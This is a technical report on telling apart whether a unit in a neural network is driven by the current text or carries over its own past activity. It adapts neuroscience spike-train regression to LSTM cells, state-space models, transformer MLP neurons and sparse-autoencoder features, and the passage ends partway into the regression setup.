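# Separating context-driven from history-driven activity in the units of neural networks

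## Two reasons a unit can be active

A language model is a neural network that predicts the next piece of a text from the text before it. For each prediction, it computes a very large number of internal quantities, called *units*, each of which takes a new value at every step through the text. Researchers who want to know what a unit represents often start by plotting its value along a passage. The plot shows when the unit is active, but the unit might be active for either of two reasons. The text may be driving it at that moment, or its activity may have carried over from a moment earlier.

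*Finding Neurons in a Haystack* (2023) describes a unit in Pythia, a family of openly available language models, that is active on French text and close to silent on almost everything else. Suppose the model reads a page of English, then a paragraph of French, then English again. The unit's activity is near zero at first, jumps at the first French words, stays high for a hundred words or so, and drops when the English returns. The unit may be detecting French afresh at every word, or the first French words may have switched it on and it stayed on by itself until the return of English switched it off. Both mechanisms would produce the same pattern. A comma, a date or an English surname inside the French paragraph doesn't distinguish them either. A unit that stays on by itself will remain active there, but so will a unit that detects French afresh, as long as the preceding words can influence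 it.

The difference affects how people should label the unit, interpret its value and expect it to respond to silencing. If the unit detects French afresh at each word, its label would be "this text is French", and a high value would describe the text at that point. Someone who silenced it at a single word would see it return at the next. If the unit is latched, its label would be something like "French began a while ago and nothing has ended it", and a high value could reflect an event two hundred words back. Once silenced, it would stay off.

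The usual intervention can't settle this last question, because it holds the neuron fixed throughout and so gives it no chance either to come back or to stay off. *Finding Neurons in a Haystack* reports a test that held the French neuron at zero on every word of every text. The model's prediction error on French rose by 8% on average in a model with 70 million parameters, but by only 0.2% in one with 6.9 billion, while other text was nearly unaffected. *Training Dynamics of Contextual N-Grams in Language Models* (2023) describes a similar test that held German neurons at the average value they take on English text. Both tests give evidence about whether the model uses the neuron, but neither can separate the two accounts.

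### Spikes, stimuli and a neuron's own past

Neuroscientists faced this problem first. A neuron in the brain signals to other neurons with *spikes*, electrical pulses that last a millisecond or two. A given neuron's spikes all look much alike, so the information is in their number and timing. The *stimulus* is whatever the experimenter presents or measures outside the neuron to explain the spikes. Aljadeff, Lansdell and colleagues (2016), in *Analysis of Neuronal Spike Trains, Deconstructed*, give as examples a flickering light, the pixels of a film, the changing spectrum of a sound and the position of an animal's whiskers. They write the neuron's response as a function of the recent stimulus and the neuron's own recent spikes.

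The neuron's own spikes belong in that function because firing changes the neuron. During the *refractory period* after a spike, the neuron at first cannot fire, and then for a short time fires less readily. For most of the auditory midbrain cells in *A Generalized Linear Model for Estimating Spectrotemporal Receptive Fields*, the fitted models showed about 5.3 milliseconds of refractoriness and then a gradual recovery. Some neurons also fire in *bursts*, several spikes in quick succession followed by a pause, so a spike a few milliseconds ago makes another more likely now.

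*The effects of cues on neurons in the basal ganglia*, a study of patients with Parkinson's disease, shows how to identify two effects of a neuron's past spikes from a fitted model. The model has one multiplier for each of the ten preceding milliseconds. If the multiplier for the last millisecond is close to zero, a neuron that has just fired will almost certainly not fire now. If the multiplier for five milliseconds ago is well above one, the neuron probably bursts. With *adaptation*, which is slower, the firing rate drifts under a constant stimulus, usually downwards. *On the stability and dynamics of stochastic spiking neuron models* represents these behaviours with two history terms, one fading over about 20 milliseconds and the other over about 100. The sign of each term determines whether past spikes suppress or encourage new ones.

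Most of these effects are brief and many are suppressive, so they are poor models for a unit that stays on through a paragraph. Bistability is a closer match. Weber and Pillow (2016), in *Capturing the Dynamical Repertoire of Single Neurons with Generalized Linear Models*, simulated a neuron that is silent until a brief pulse of current arrives and then fires steadily with no further input. The regression model they fitted to its spikes reproduced this behaviour. In the model's weights, each spike raises the chance of another about 10 milliseconds later, so the firing sustains itself until a second, well-timed pulse stops it. An experimenter who saw only the spikes might well assume that a stimulus had lasted as long as the firing did.

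### What there is to measure in a language model

A language model takes in text as *tokens*, which are words or pieces of words. Most current models are transformers, which process each token through a stack of *layers*. Each token position has a long list of numbers, the *residual stream*, which every layer takes as input and adds to. A layer has two parts. The first, *attention*, computes a weight for each earlier token and brings in a weighted sum of information from those positions. The second, the multilayer perceptron (MLP), works on one position at a time. Each *MLP neuron* computes a weighted sum of the numbers at that position and applies a fixed nonlinear function to it. No connection runs from an MLP neuron's value at one token to its own value at the next.

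*Recurrent networks*, an older design, do have that connection. In the LSTM (long short-term memory network), each *recurrent cell* holds a value $c_t$ at step $t$, and the update is

$$c_t = f_t\,c_{t-1} + i_t\,g_t$$

where $g_t$ is new material, $i_t$ sets how much of it enters, and $f_t$, the forget gate, lies between 0 and 1 and sets how much of the old value survives. With the forget gate at 0.99 and nothing new coming in, about 37% of a value is left after 100 steps. That span, the time a dependence on the past takes to decay to about 37% of its starting value, is its *timescale*.

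Karpathy, Johnson and Fei-Fei (2015), in *Visualizing and Understanding Recurrent Networks*, trained LSTMs to predict *War and Peace* and the Linux source code one character at a time. They found a cell that turns on inside quotation marks and stays on, in one example for about 230 characters, although training could pass error signals back over only 100. So at least some real units do switch on once and stay on, in networks built to allow it.

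The other kind of unit comes from a second network, a *sparse autoencoder* (SAE), which learns to rewrite a layer's activations as a sum of a few directions from a large dictionary. These directions, called *features*, tend to be easier to interpret than single MLP neurons, which often respond to several unrelated things. In the basic design, a feature's value at a token is a weighted sum of the numbers in the residual stream at that token, with negative results set to zero.

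SAE features for particular languages are now well documented. *Sparse Autoencoders Can Capture Language-Specific Concepts Across Diverse Languages* (2025) describes tests of whether they can detect the input's language and change the output's language. However, sustained activity on French text is weak evidence that a feature concerns French. In *LangFIR*, Wong, Sajjad and Siddique (2026) collected the features of Llama 3.1 8B that were active in every one of 100 sentences of a language, then discarded those that were just as consistently active on random strings of tokens. This removed nearly all of them, typically leaving fewer than five per language. The discarded features appeared to respond to things like punctuation and whitespace. Labelling a unit "French" can also be too broad. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (2026) includes a neuron automatically labelled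 "French connectors or conjunctions", which would activate repeatedly in any French paragraph.

### The current token, the earlier text and the unit's own past

"The text is driving it" covers two things that are worth keeping apart, so a unit's activity has three possible sources:

- the current token (the word *maison* is French wherever it stands);
- the earlier text (a comma is French only by its surroundings);
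- the unit's own earlier value.

Deng, Wan and colleagues (2025), in *Unveiling Language-Specific Features in Large Language Models via Sparse Autoencoders*, separated the current token's effect from other sources of activity by holding the token fixed. They measured a French feature on French nouns alone and on the same nouns at the end of a Spanish sentence. The Spanish words lowered the French feature's activity and raised that of a Spanish feature, more so in the deeper layers. Since the nouns were the same in both cases, the current token can't explain these changes.

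But the experiment doesn't separate the other two sources. Putting a Spanish sentence before the noun changes both the earlier text and the Spanish feature's activity one token earlier. From these measurements alone, we can't tell whether the feature's raised activity on a French noun is a new response to the Spanish words or is left over from its activity on them.

Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues (2026), in *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model*, found the same ambiguity in residual-stream directions that represent emotions in Claude Sonnet 4.5. They gave the model two messages that differed in one word, saying that a user's marriage had been "really good" or "really hard" lately, followed by identical sentences about an anniversary party. In the late layers, the "happy" direction kept different values through the identical sentences, which looks like a persistent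 mood. They then searched for a direction that reflects a speaker's emotion at every token, whether or not it is relevant there. A classifier beat chance on held-out dialogues (39% to 83% correct, depending on the scenario, where guessing gives under 7%), but on ordinary documents the passages that activated it most had little to do with emotion. They interpret the emotion directions as local, with attention retrieving the emotion from earlier positions when it is relevant, but allow that a lasting state might exist in a form their linear method would miss. When monitoring such a direction, a low value at one token therefore doesn't rule out the emotion reappearing at a later one.

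The terms for these ideas have conflicting meanings in different literatures, so this report uses the definitions below. *Context* is the text the network has received so far, including the current token, and corresponds to the stimulus in neuroscience. *Earlier text* is the context without the current token. *Context-driven activity* is the part of a unit's activity that the context explains, and *history-driven activity* is the part that the unit's own earlier values explain beyond what the context explains. *Carry-over* is a causal effect of a unit's earlier value on its later value, rather than a correlation between the two.

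*Priors in Time* (Lubana, Rager and colleagues, 2025) divides activity differently. Its method, Temporal Feature Analysis, splits a layer's activity into a "contextual" part, which is predictable from earlier activity, and a "stimulus-driven" remainder. The word "history" is also ambiguous, since neuroscientists speak of both stimulus history and spike history.

| Source of activity | Counterpart in neuroscience | Where Lubana and colleagues' split puts it |
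|---|---|---|
| Current token | present stimulus | "stimulus-driven", except what earlier activity already predicts |
| Earlier text | stimulus history | "contextual", as far as earlier activity predicts it |
| Unit's own earlier value | spike history | "contextual" |

A unit that carries its own past activity forward would therefore be "contextual" in their terms but history-driven as defined above. A reader who misses this difference in terminology between the two literatures will mistake one kind of unit for the other.

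A real neuron never responds to the same stimulus with exactly the same spikes, so its past activity can hold information that the stimulus lacks. A language model, however, computes the same values whenever it receives the same text, apart from small numerical differences, and a unit's earlier values are determined by the earlier text. A unit's history would therefore explain nothing beyond a complete description of the context. Nobody has such a description, so in practice "beyond the context" means beyond the features of the context that someone chose to measure. This problem doesn't affect carry-over, because carry-over is a claim about causes.

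### Regression, variance explained and autocorrelation

A *regression* predicts one measured quantity from a weighted sum of others, the *covariates*, with the weights that make the errors smallest. Suppose a unit takes the values 0, 1, 2, 1 on four English tokens and then 8, 7, 8, 9 on four French ones. (The numbers are invented, and chosen to come out clean.) Let the only covariate be 1 for a French token and 0 for an English one. The best fit is then

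$$\text{activity} = 1 + 7 \times \text{French}$$

*Variance explained* is the share of the variation in the values that the regression accounts for. The eight values have a mean of 4.5, and their squared distances from it sum to 102. Their squared distances from the fitted values, 1 and 8, sum to 4, so the regression explains $1 - 4/102$, or about 96%, of the variance.

*Autocorrelation* is the correlation of a series with a copy of itself shifted by some number of steps, the *lag*. At a lag of one token, the autocorrelation of this series is 0.53, so high values tend to follow high values and low values tend to follow low ones. Nothing carries over from one token to the next, however. Each value is 1 in English or 8 in French, plus a little jitter. A regression whose only covariate is the unit's previous value, a *history term*, explains about half the variance, but only because French tokens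 come in runs. When the regression also includes the language as a covariate, the weight on the previous value is exactly zero.

The same caution applies to real measurements. Lubana and colleagues expressed a layer's activity at one token in terms of its activity at the previous 500 tokens, and accounted for up to 80% of the variance. Slowly changing subject matter would produce a high figure even without carry-over. In the invented series, this problem was easy to correct because the right covariate, whether the text was French, was known in advance. For a unit nobody has labelled yet, the right covariate is unknown, and a history term will absorb whatever the context covariates miss.

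The work therefore starts with the architecture, since carry-over can only occur where a connection could produce it. The next step is to fit a regression with context and history terms and convert its fit into signal-to-noise ratios. Experiments then change the earlier text or the unit's earlier value directly, alongside an analysis of the whole layer. Any claim about what the unit encodes must come after checks for false results caused by slow signals.

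## Checking whether the architecture lets a unit carry its own past

A network's update equations show whether a unit's value at one token can affect the same unit's value at a later token. Checking them requires no data and sometimes answers the question before anyone fits a model. An LSTM cell can carry its own past, but an MLP neuron in a standard transformer can't when the text is fixed, even if it stays active for a whole paragraph.

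### LSTM cells

In the LSTM update, $c_t = f_t\,c_{t-1} + i_t\,g_t$, the network computes the gates and the new material from two things: the current input $x_t$, and $h_{t-1}$, the previous outputs of all the cells in the layer. Mahto, Turek and colleagues (2020), in *Multi-timescale Representation Learning in LSTM Language Models*, give the equations in full:

$$\begin{aligned} f_t &= \sigma(W_f\,x_t + U_f\,h_{t-1} + b_f)\\ i_t &= \sigma(W_i\,x_t + U_i\,h_{t-1} + b_i)\\ g_t &= \tanh(W_g\,x_t + U_g\,h_{t-1} + b_g) \end{aligned}$$

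Each $W$ and $U$ is a table of learned weights, each $b$ is a learned constant, and $\sigma$ maps its input to a value between 0 and 1.

To derive a timescale, Mahto and colleagues assume that the input is zero after some step and ignore the influence of $h_{t-1}$. The forget gate is then a constant $f$, and the fraction of a value that survives $k$ steps is $f^k = e^{k \ln f}$. It reaches $1/e$, or about 37%, after

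$$T = -\frac{1}{\ln f}$$

steps. That gives about 9.5 tokens for a gate of 0.9, 99.5 for 0.99 and 999.5 for 0.999, so small differences close to 1 matter a great deal.

On real text the gate changes from token to token, and Mahto and colleagues put its average into the same formula, which can give a misleading timescale. Suppose a cell's forget gate is 1 on nine tokens and 0 on the tenth, a full stop. The average is 0.9 and the estimated timescale is 9.5 tokens, but the cell keeps its value intact until the full stop and then loses all of it. Multiplying the actual gate values between two tokens gives the correct surviving fraction.

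Ignoring $h_{t-1}$ also hides a route by which a cell can carry its own past. A cell's value contributes to the layer's outputs, which feed into the gates and new material of every cell, including that one, at the next step. Even with its forget gate at zero, a cell could stay active if its output strongly drove new material of the same sign, so a low forget gate is not enough to rule out carry-over.

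The forget gate depends on the input and multiplies the cell's previous value, so context changes how much of that value carries over. If a cell holds 10 and nothing new is added, its next value is 9.9 when the gate is 0.99 at an ordinary word, and 1 when the gate is 0.1 at a closing quotation mark. No single weight on the previous value is right for both tokens, so a regression that adds a context term to a history term will fit a compromise between the two weights.

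### State-space models and spiking models

State-space models are a newer family of recurrent networks, of which Mamba is the best known. Lahoti, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Mamba-3*, write the update of its second version as

$$h_t = \alpha_t\,h_{t-1} + \gamma_t\,B_t\,x_t, \qquad \alpha_t = e^{\Delta_t A_t}, \qquad \gamma_t = \Delta_t$$

Here $h_t$ is a list of state values, $A_t$ is a negative number, and $B_t$ sets how the input enters each state value. The layer computes the step size $\Delta_t$ from the current token. According to *Mamba* (2023), a large step resets the state in favour of the current input, while a small step keeps the state and ignores the input. In the simplest case the update reduces to a single gate, $h_t = (1-g_t)\,h_{t-1} + g_t\,x_t$.

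Unlike an LSTM's gates, these decay factors don't depend on the layer's own previous outputs. A state value affects its own later values only through $\alpha_t$, so the surviving fraction is exactly the product of the decays. In *LongMamba*, Ye, Xia and colleagues (2025) write that product as $\exp(A\sum_k \Delta_k)$, summing over the tokens in between. The surviving fraction therefore depends on the total of the step sizes, not the number of tokens. With $A=-1$, a hundred tokens with a step of 0.01 each leave 37% of a value, while one token with a step of 5 leaves less than 1%.

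The amount of carry-over also varies within a single layer. Ye and colleagues examined channels (groups of state values that share an input) in a Mamba model with 130 million parameters. Some channels depended only on nearby tokens, while others depended on the whole 2,000-token length of the training texts.

Mamba-3 makes a history term harder to interpret because its update also adds the previous token's input directly, and a regression could easily attribute that input's effect to the unit's previous value. Its state is also complex-valued, which *TIDES* (2026) notes is unique within the family. A complex state can rotate as it decays, so a high value may become negative a few tokens later, and the unit would not appear to stay on despite its strong carry-over.

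The units closest to biological neurons are in *NEURONSPARK* (Tang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026), a language model with 1.1 billion parameters. Each unit keeps a "membrane" value that decays by a token-dependent factor and takes in new input. When the value passes a threshold, the unit emits a spike and resets by subtracting the threshold from the value. Past input can therefore carry over into later activity, while a past spike suppresses it. The model takes 12 internal steps per token, so without resets, a decay factor of 0.99 per step would give a timescale of about 100 steps, or 8 tokens.

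### Why a transformer's neuron can't reach its own future

Oncescu, Morwani and colleagues (2026), in *The Recurrent Transformer*, set out the equations of a standard transformer layer. Without the normalisation steps and scaling constants, which don't affect the argument, layer $\ell$ computes

$$\begin{aligned} a_t^{\ell} &= \sum_{j \le t} w_{tj}^{\ell}\,V^{\ell} r_j^{\ell-1}\\ n_t^{\ell} &= \varphi\!\left(u \cdot (r_t^{\ell-1} + a_t^{\ell})\right)\\ r_t^{\ell} &= r_t^{\ell-1} + a_t^{\ell} + m_t^{\ell} \end{aligned}$$

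The residual stream at position $t$ after layer $\ell$ is $r_t^{\ell}$. Attention computes both its output $a_t^{\ell}$ and its weights $w$ from $r^{\ell-1}$. The neuron of interest, $n_t^{\ell}$, has input weights $u$ and nonlinear function $\varphi$. The combined output of all the layer's neurons is $m_t^{\ell}$.

Now change the neuron's value at an early position $s$ and follow the change towards a later position $t$.

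1. The change enters $m_s^{\ell}$ and so the residual stream $r_s^{\ell}$, at position $s$ only.
2. Attention in layer $\ell$ takes its input from $r^{\ell-1}$, which doesn't contain the change. The change can't move to another position until the attention in layer $\ell+1$.
3. Every layer passes its output upwards only. Apart from $r_s^{\ell}$, the change can therefore affect nothing outside the layers above $\ell$.
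4. The neuron's value at $t$ depends only on $r_1^{\ell-1}, \dots, r_t^{\ell-1}$, and none of these has changed. The value at $t$ is exactly what it was.

The number of positions between $s$ and $t$ does not matter, because no path leads from a layer to a lower one. The argument also holds for models such as Pythia, which compute a layer's attention and MLP in parallel.

This rules out one of the two explanations for the French neuron in Pythia, that it switched on at the first French word and then kept itself on. The model computes the neuron's value afresh at every word, from the current token and from what lower layers have gathered from the earlier text. Silencing the neuron at one word would leave its value at the next word unchanged. If a regression gives the neuron a nonzero history term, the term reflects a correlation through shared input, because the same earlier French words helped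 produce both the current value and the previous one.

The restriction affects what transformers can do. Tirosh, Amos and Geva (2026), in *Pretraining Latent Information Feedback Transformers with Teacher Supervision*, trained two-layer models to track five objects through a series of rearrangements. The standard transformer performed at chance on series of 12 or more rearrangements, even with eight times the baseline amount of training. A model of the same depth that passed its output state to the next position solved series of every length up to 16, the longest in training.

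Many recent models combine both designs. Lahoti and colleagues report that developers now build recurrent layers into large hybrid models. Qwen3.5-4B-Base, for example, mixes attention with a recurrent layer called Gated DeltaNet. The states inside the recurrent layers carry over from one token to the next, but the activations of the MLP neurons don't, because a recurrent layer also takes its input from the layer below and sends its output upwards. Anyone studying a hybrid therefore has to check the particular unit, since the answer can differ within the same model.

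The proof concerns a single neuron's effect on itself, so it doesn't rule out a transformer keeping a state in some other form. *Looped Transformers under the Jacobian Lens* (2026) cites Gurnee and colleagues for the point that a network without recurrence can imitate recurrent steps, up to one per layer. Different neurons in successive layers could pass information along without any of them affecting its own later value.

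### Directions that attention copies forward

SAE features need more care because each corresponds to a direction in the residual stream, and the same direction may be present in several layers. Suppose that after layer 3, a "French" direction is present only at position 10, with strength 5. In layer 4, position 20 attends to position 10 with weight 0.6, and attention copies the direction unchanged. If nothing else in layer 4 alters the direction, a feature that measures its strength after that layer will be 5 at position 10 and 3 at position 20.

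Setting the direction to zero at position 10 after layer 4 leaves position 20 at 3, as the proof requires. Setting it to zero at the same position after layer 3 brings both positions to zero. The layer-4 feature therefore has no carry-over, but if "the unit" means the direction at any layer where it occurs, the unit does. A researcher has to decide which of these the claim is about and intervene at the matching layer.

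Deng and colleagues found that a Spanish feature was more active on French nouns after a Spanish sentence. The feature's earlier value in the same layer can't have caused the increase. Attention may have copied a Spanish direction from lower layers, or the lower layers may have recomputed the language from the earlier words. Copying doesn't have to fade with distance, because attention can reach back two hundred tokens in one step.

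### Generated text and repeated layers

When a model writes text, each sampled token becomes the next input. Tirosh and colleagues describe this as the only route from a standard transformer's upper layers back to its lower ones, and a narrow one, since a token from a vocabulary of 100,000 carries at most about 17 bits. The French neuron might make a French word more likely, and that word would then activate the neuron again. This is carry-over, because the earlier value caused the later one, but it isn't history-driven activity, since the sampled word is part of the context. Running the model on a fixed text closes this route.

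Looped transformers apply the same layers several times before each prediction. In a simple version from *Byte Language Models* (2026), the whole stack $\Phi$ runs four times:

$$H^{(r)} = \Phi\!\left(H^{(r-1)}\right), \qquad r = 1, \dots, 4$$

In a looped model, a neuron's output at an early position in one pass can reach the same neuron at a later position in the next pass. *A Mechanistic Analysis of Looped Reasoning Language Models* (Blayney, Arroyo and colleagues, 2026) calls each execution of a layer a *virtual layer*. The proof still holds for virtual layers, because a neuron's value in pass 2 can affect its values in passes 3 and 4 but not its pass-2 value at another position. Recording each pass separately therefore removes the ambiguity that averaging over passes would reintroduce.

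High similarity between passes doesn't show that a value has survived. Blayney and colleagues found that three of the four looped models they studied (Huginn-0125, a retrofitted Llama and Parcae) quickly settled to a fixed point, where further passes change almost nothing. The fourth, Ouro, kept drifting. In the retrofitted Llama, the linear part of the update shrinks the old state to at most about 0.48 of its size per pass in the long run, which would leave about 0.3% after eight passes. The model also receives the original input again at every pass, so it can keep the values constant by recomputing them.

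### Models that feed their hidden states back

Several designs from 2026 add a direct connection from one token's internal state to the next token's computation. *Trading Depth for Time in Recurrent Transformers* (2026) gives the general form:

$$h_t = F\!\left(E[x_t],\, h_{t-1};\, C_{<t}\right)$$

where $E[x_t]$ represents the current token, $h_{t-1}$ is the previous token's final hidden state and $C_{<t}$ holds what attention needs from earlier positions. The layers that the connection links determine which neurons can carry over. If the state leaves after layer $p$ and enters at layer $q$, a neuron in layer $\ell$ can reach its own future only when $q \le \ell \le p$. A neuron above the exit never contributes to the state, and one below the entrance never receives it.

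*Latent Recurrent Transformer* (2026) takes the state from a high layer. *Full-bandwidth transformer* (2026) describes related designs that send a late-middle state back to an early-middle layer, so the neurons at both ends of the network have no carry-over. The earlier network in *Addressing Some Limitations of Transformers with Feedback Memory* (2020) makes the representations from all layers available to every later position.

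In Oncescu and colleagues' Recurrent Transformer, attention to earlier positions uses each layer's output at those positions instead of its input. This breaks step 2 of the proof, so a neuron can influence its own later activity within the same layer.

Developers can also add carry-over to a finished model. In *The Temporal Residual*, Cai, Zhu and Arora (2026) gave Qwen3.5-4B-Base a second residual stream that passes from each token to the next, using only 2,752 new parameters. They then trained a version to answer questions after a run of meaningless filler tokens. On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, accuracy rose from 21% with no filler to 40% with about a thousand filler tokens. Zeroing the carried state at the filler tokens removed the gain. This result, from a single training run, shows that the model relies on the carried state as a whole, not that any particular neuron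 carries over. The learned weights narrow the search for such neurons, because the layers from 20 of 32 upwards write almost nothing to the carried stream. Neurons there therefore have hardly any way to affect their own later activity.

In these models, how much carry-over a researcher can find depends on how they run the text. Generation passes the state along at every token. Cai and colleagues' training method starts with an empty carried state and processes all tokens in parallel several times. With six passes, a chain of carry-over can have at most five links. Tirosh and colleagues' model can process a prompt without fed-back states and start using them when it generates, so the same neuron might carry over its past in the answer but not in the prompt.

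### Where the "noise" comes from

With fixed weights, a unit's value at token $t$ is a function of the tokens so far, $F(x_1, \dots, x_t)$, so unlike a real neuron's response, it doesn't vary between runs on the same tokens. Sampling is random, but it affects the units only through the tokens it produces.

Besides rounding, another exception in practice is that Huginn-0125, the retrofitted Llama and Parcae start their loops from a random state. This state probably matters less in later passes because these models settle, though different starting states may settle at different points. An LSTM that keeps its state between documents is also an exception, since its context includes earlier documents, and its activity will look random to anyone who leaves those out.

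If a regression predicts $\hat n_t$ from a few covariates, the error is

$$\varepsilon_t = F(x_1, \dots, x_t) - \hat n_t$$

which is again a function of the text. In the invented series from the previous section, the values on four French tokens were 8, 7, 8 and 9, and the regression predicted 8 for each. If those numbers came from a language model, a second run on the same text would give 8, 7, 8 and 9 again. The differences would reflect something about the tokens that the French covariate misses, perhaps word length or position in the sentence. Repeating the text and averaging, the usual way to estimate noise in a neuron, would reduce this error by nothing at all. Better covariates could reduce it, in principle to zero.

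If the covariates omit the subject of a passage, the error may stay positive throughout the passage, and a history term will absorb it even in a standard transformer.

Determinism also means that a recurrent unit has two equally accurate descriptions. Ye and colleagues expand Mamba's recurrence into a sum over earlier inputs. In the notation above, and starting from an empty state,

$$h_t = \sum_{j \le t} \Big(\prod_{k=j+1}^{t} \alpha_k\Big)\,\gamma_j\,B_j\,x_j$$

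The right-hand side contains no earlier state, only inputs and decay factors computed from them. It gives the same values as the step-by-step update, so we can't choose between the two descriptions from recordings alone. They differ only when someone changes $h_{t-1}$ directly and leaves the text unchanged. Changing the text instead tests whether earlier text affects a unit's value by any route. Chien, Zhang and Honey (2020), in *Mapping the Timescale Organization of Neural Language Models*, ran LSTMs on the same words after different openings. Any difference in a unit's value had to come from the earlier text, but it could have come through the unit's own past or through other cells.

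The table lists what a history term can mean for each kind of unit. For every kind, the term may also reflect context that the covariates omit.

| Unit and architecture | Possible carry-over | What a nonzero history term can mean |
|---|---|---|
| LSTM cell | Yes, through the forget gate and the layer's previous outputs | Retention averaged over different gate values |
| Mamba or Mamba-2 state value | Yes, only through its decay factor | Retention averaged over different step sizes |
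| Mamba-3 state value | Yes, with rotation | Retention, possibly with a change of sign, or the previous token's input |
| Spiking unit in NeuronSpark | Yes, through decay and reset | Persistence, suppression after a spike, or a mixture |
| MLP neuron in a standard transformer or hybrid, fixed text | None | Correlation through shared input only |
| SAE feature in a standard transformer, fixed text | None within its layer | Shared input, including a direction copied from lower layers |
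| MLP neuron or SAE feature while the model generates text | Yes, through sampled tokens | Effects of the unit on the text, if the covariates miss them |
| Neuron in a looped transformer | Yes, from one pass to a later one | Influence between passes, if the recording mixes them |
| Neuron in a model with hidden-state feedback | Yes, if its layer lies between entrance and exit | Real carry-over, depending on how the researcher runs the text |
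| Neuron in the Recurrent Transformer | Yes, through attention in its own layer | Real carry-over from any earlier position |

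## Fitting a regression with context terms and history terms

The *point-process generalized linear model* (GLM) is neuroscientists' standard regression for a neuron that responds both to a stimulus and to its own earlier spikes. It has separate weights for the stimulus and the past spikes, so a researcher can see how much the neuron's history adds to the prediction. Researchers can adapt the design to language models, but it needs some changes because a unit has a value at every token, while a neuron spikes at particular moments. Fitting the model is routine, but the history weights are harder to interpret because they also pick up whatever the context covariates have missed.

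### The model for spikes

The model predicts the *conditional intensity*, which is the neuron's firing rate at a given moment in light of everything that has happened so far. Sarmashghi, Jadhav and Eden (2021), in *Efficient spline regression for neural spiking data*, define it as

$$\lambda(t \mid H(t)) = \lim_{\Delta \to 0} \frac{P(\text{one spike between } t \text{ and } t+\Delta \mid H(t))}{\Delta}$$

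where $H(t)$ is the record of past spikes. In a short enough time bin, $\lambda\Delta$ is roughly the probability of a spike. A neuron firing at 20 spikes per second has about a 2% chance of a spike in any one millisecond.

The logarithm of the intensity is a sum of stimulus terms and history terms:

$$\log \lambda(t) = \mu + \sum_i \theta_i\, g_i(s(t)) + \sum_j \gamma_j\, f_j(H(t))$$

Here $\mu$ sets the baseline rate, $s(t)$ is the stimulus, including its recent past, and $\theta_i$ and $\gamma_j$ are the weights to fit. The sum is the logarithm of the rate, so each term multiplies the rate by the term's exponential. A history term of 0.7 about doubles the rate, and one of −3 cuts it to about 5%.

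NeMoS's *Fit injected current*, a tutorial for a software package that fits these models, has a simple example with no history terms. Experimenters injected current into a neuron from a mouse's visual cortex, and the fitted model was

$$\log(\text{spikes per millisecond}) = -9.83 + 0.054 \times \text{current in picoamperes}$$

The software warned that the fit had not fully converged. In the fitted model, each extra 10 picoamperes of current multiplies the firing rate by about 1.7, and the predicted rate at 100 picoamperes is about 12 spikes per second. The real neuron's firing weakened while the current stayed on. This model can't reproduce that because it always predicts the same rate for the same current. A term for either earlier current or earlier spikes could produce the decline, so we can't tell from the decline alone which to add.

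A history term that covers 100 milliseconds in one-millisecond steps would need 100 weights, most of them poorly determined. Researchers instead build it from a few fixed curves, called *basis functions* (the $f_j$ above), and fit one weight per curve. Sarmashghi and colleagues compared several kinds on 45 neurons from a rat's hippocampus, with the rat's position on a track as the stimulus. Indicator functions are constant over one interval and zero elsewhere, so their weighted sum is a staircase. Raised cosines are overlapping bumps that widen further back in time. Splines are smooth curves joined at chosen control points. Standard splines gave uncertain estimates just after a spike, where a neuron in its refractory period produces hardly any data. Sarmashghi and colleagues reduced the uncertainty by assuming the curve is flat at its ends.

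To fit the weights, researchers use *maximum likelihood*: they choose the weights that make the recorded spikes most probable. If the count $y_t$ in each bin follows a Poisson distribution, as in Weber and Pillow's models, the quantity to maximise is

$$\sum_t \big[\, y_t \log(\lambda_t \Delta) - \lambda_t \Delta \,\big]$$

apart from a constant. The first part rewards a high rate where spikes occurred, and the second penalises a high rate everywhere. With an exponential intensity this function has no false peaks, so a search that goes uphill will normally reach the best fit. The exception is the subject of *The problem of perfect predictors in statistical spike train models* (2021). If a neuron never fires within two milliseconds of a spike, the best weight for that interval is minus infinity, and the search never settles.

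The usual check on the finished model is *time rescaling*. The researcher adds up the fitted intensity between each spike and the next:

$$z_k = \int_{t_k}^{t_{k+1}} \lambda(t)\,dt$$

A gap of 50 milliseconds at 20 spikes per second gives $z = 1$, and so does a gap of 25 milliseconds at 40 per second. If the model is right, the $z_k$ are independent draws from an exponential distribution with mean 1. *Neuronal Spike Train Analysis in Likelihood Space* describes the standard Kolmogorov-Smirnov plot, which compares the cumulative distribution of the $z_k$ with that of the exponential. A correct model gives a line close to 45 degrees. A model that ignores refractoriness deviates from that line because it predicts more short gaps than the data contain. *Sparse high-dimensional decomposition of non-primary auditory cortical receptive fields* adds a test of whether successive rescaled gaps are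 correlated, and applies both tests to held-out spikes.

### A study in which history terms changed the conclusion

Devilbiss, Jenison and Berridge (2012), in *Stress-Induced Impairment of a Working Memory Task*, studied how loud noise affects memory in five rats. After a delay of 10 to 40 seconds, each rat had to enter the arm of a T-shaped maze that it had not visited last. The rats chose correctly 93% of the time with quiet background noise and 65% with loud noise.

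Electrodes in the rats' prefrontal cortex recorded 339 neurons of the type under study. Loud noise raised the average firing rate during the delay to 127% of baseline, but the rats' performance got worse. This is puzzling if sustained firing during a delay is the memory itself, as many neuroscientists think. Someone who looked only at the rates might conclude that stress had strengthened the memory signal.

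Devilbiss and colleagues then fitted a GLM with covariates for the noise level, the six phases of the task and the neuron's own spikes in ten earlier bins of 250 milliseconds. The exponential of each history weight is the factor by which past spiking multiplies the present rate. Under quiet conditions, the average factor was smaller for earlier bins but stayed above 1 for the full 2.5 seconds. Loud noise lowered the factors overall ($p = 0.003$). Under noise, the neurons fired more during the delay, but their firing depended less on their own earlier firing. Devilbiss and colleagues propose that this weaker dependence contributed to the memory failures.

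But the effect was small. In a second model that isolated the delay, the additional factors averaged 1.08 over the first 1.5 seconds of history, and noise significantly lowered the factor in only two individual bins. The context covariates were also coarse. A single "delay" covariate covers up to 40 seconds, in which a rat may stand still, turn round or sniff at the gate. If such behaviour drives a neuron and lasts a second or so, it will raise the history weights, and loud noise could well change the behaviour. The history factors dropped whether or not the model included the task phases, so the phases are an unlikely explanation, but behaviour within a phase could still explain the drop. The model revealed a real change in predictability that the firing rates didn't show, but this isn't yet evidence that the neurons themselves retain less.

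### From spikes to activations

In a language model the token takes the place of the time bin. An MLP neuron or a recurrent cell has a real value $y_t$ at every token, so an ordinary linear regression with lagged values will do:

$$y_t = \beta_0 + \sum_i \beta_i\, c_{i,t} + \sum_{k=1}^{K} \gamma_k\, y_{t-k} + \varepsilon_t$$

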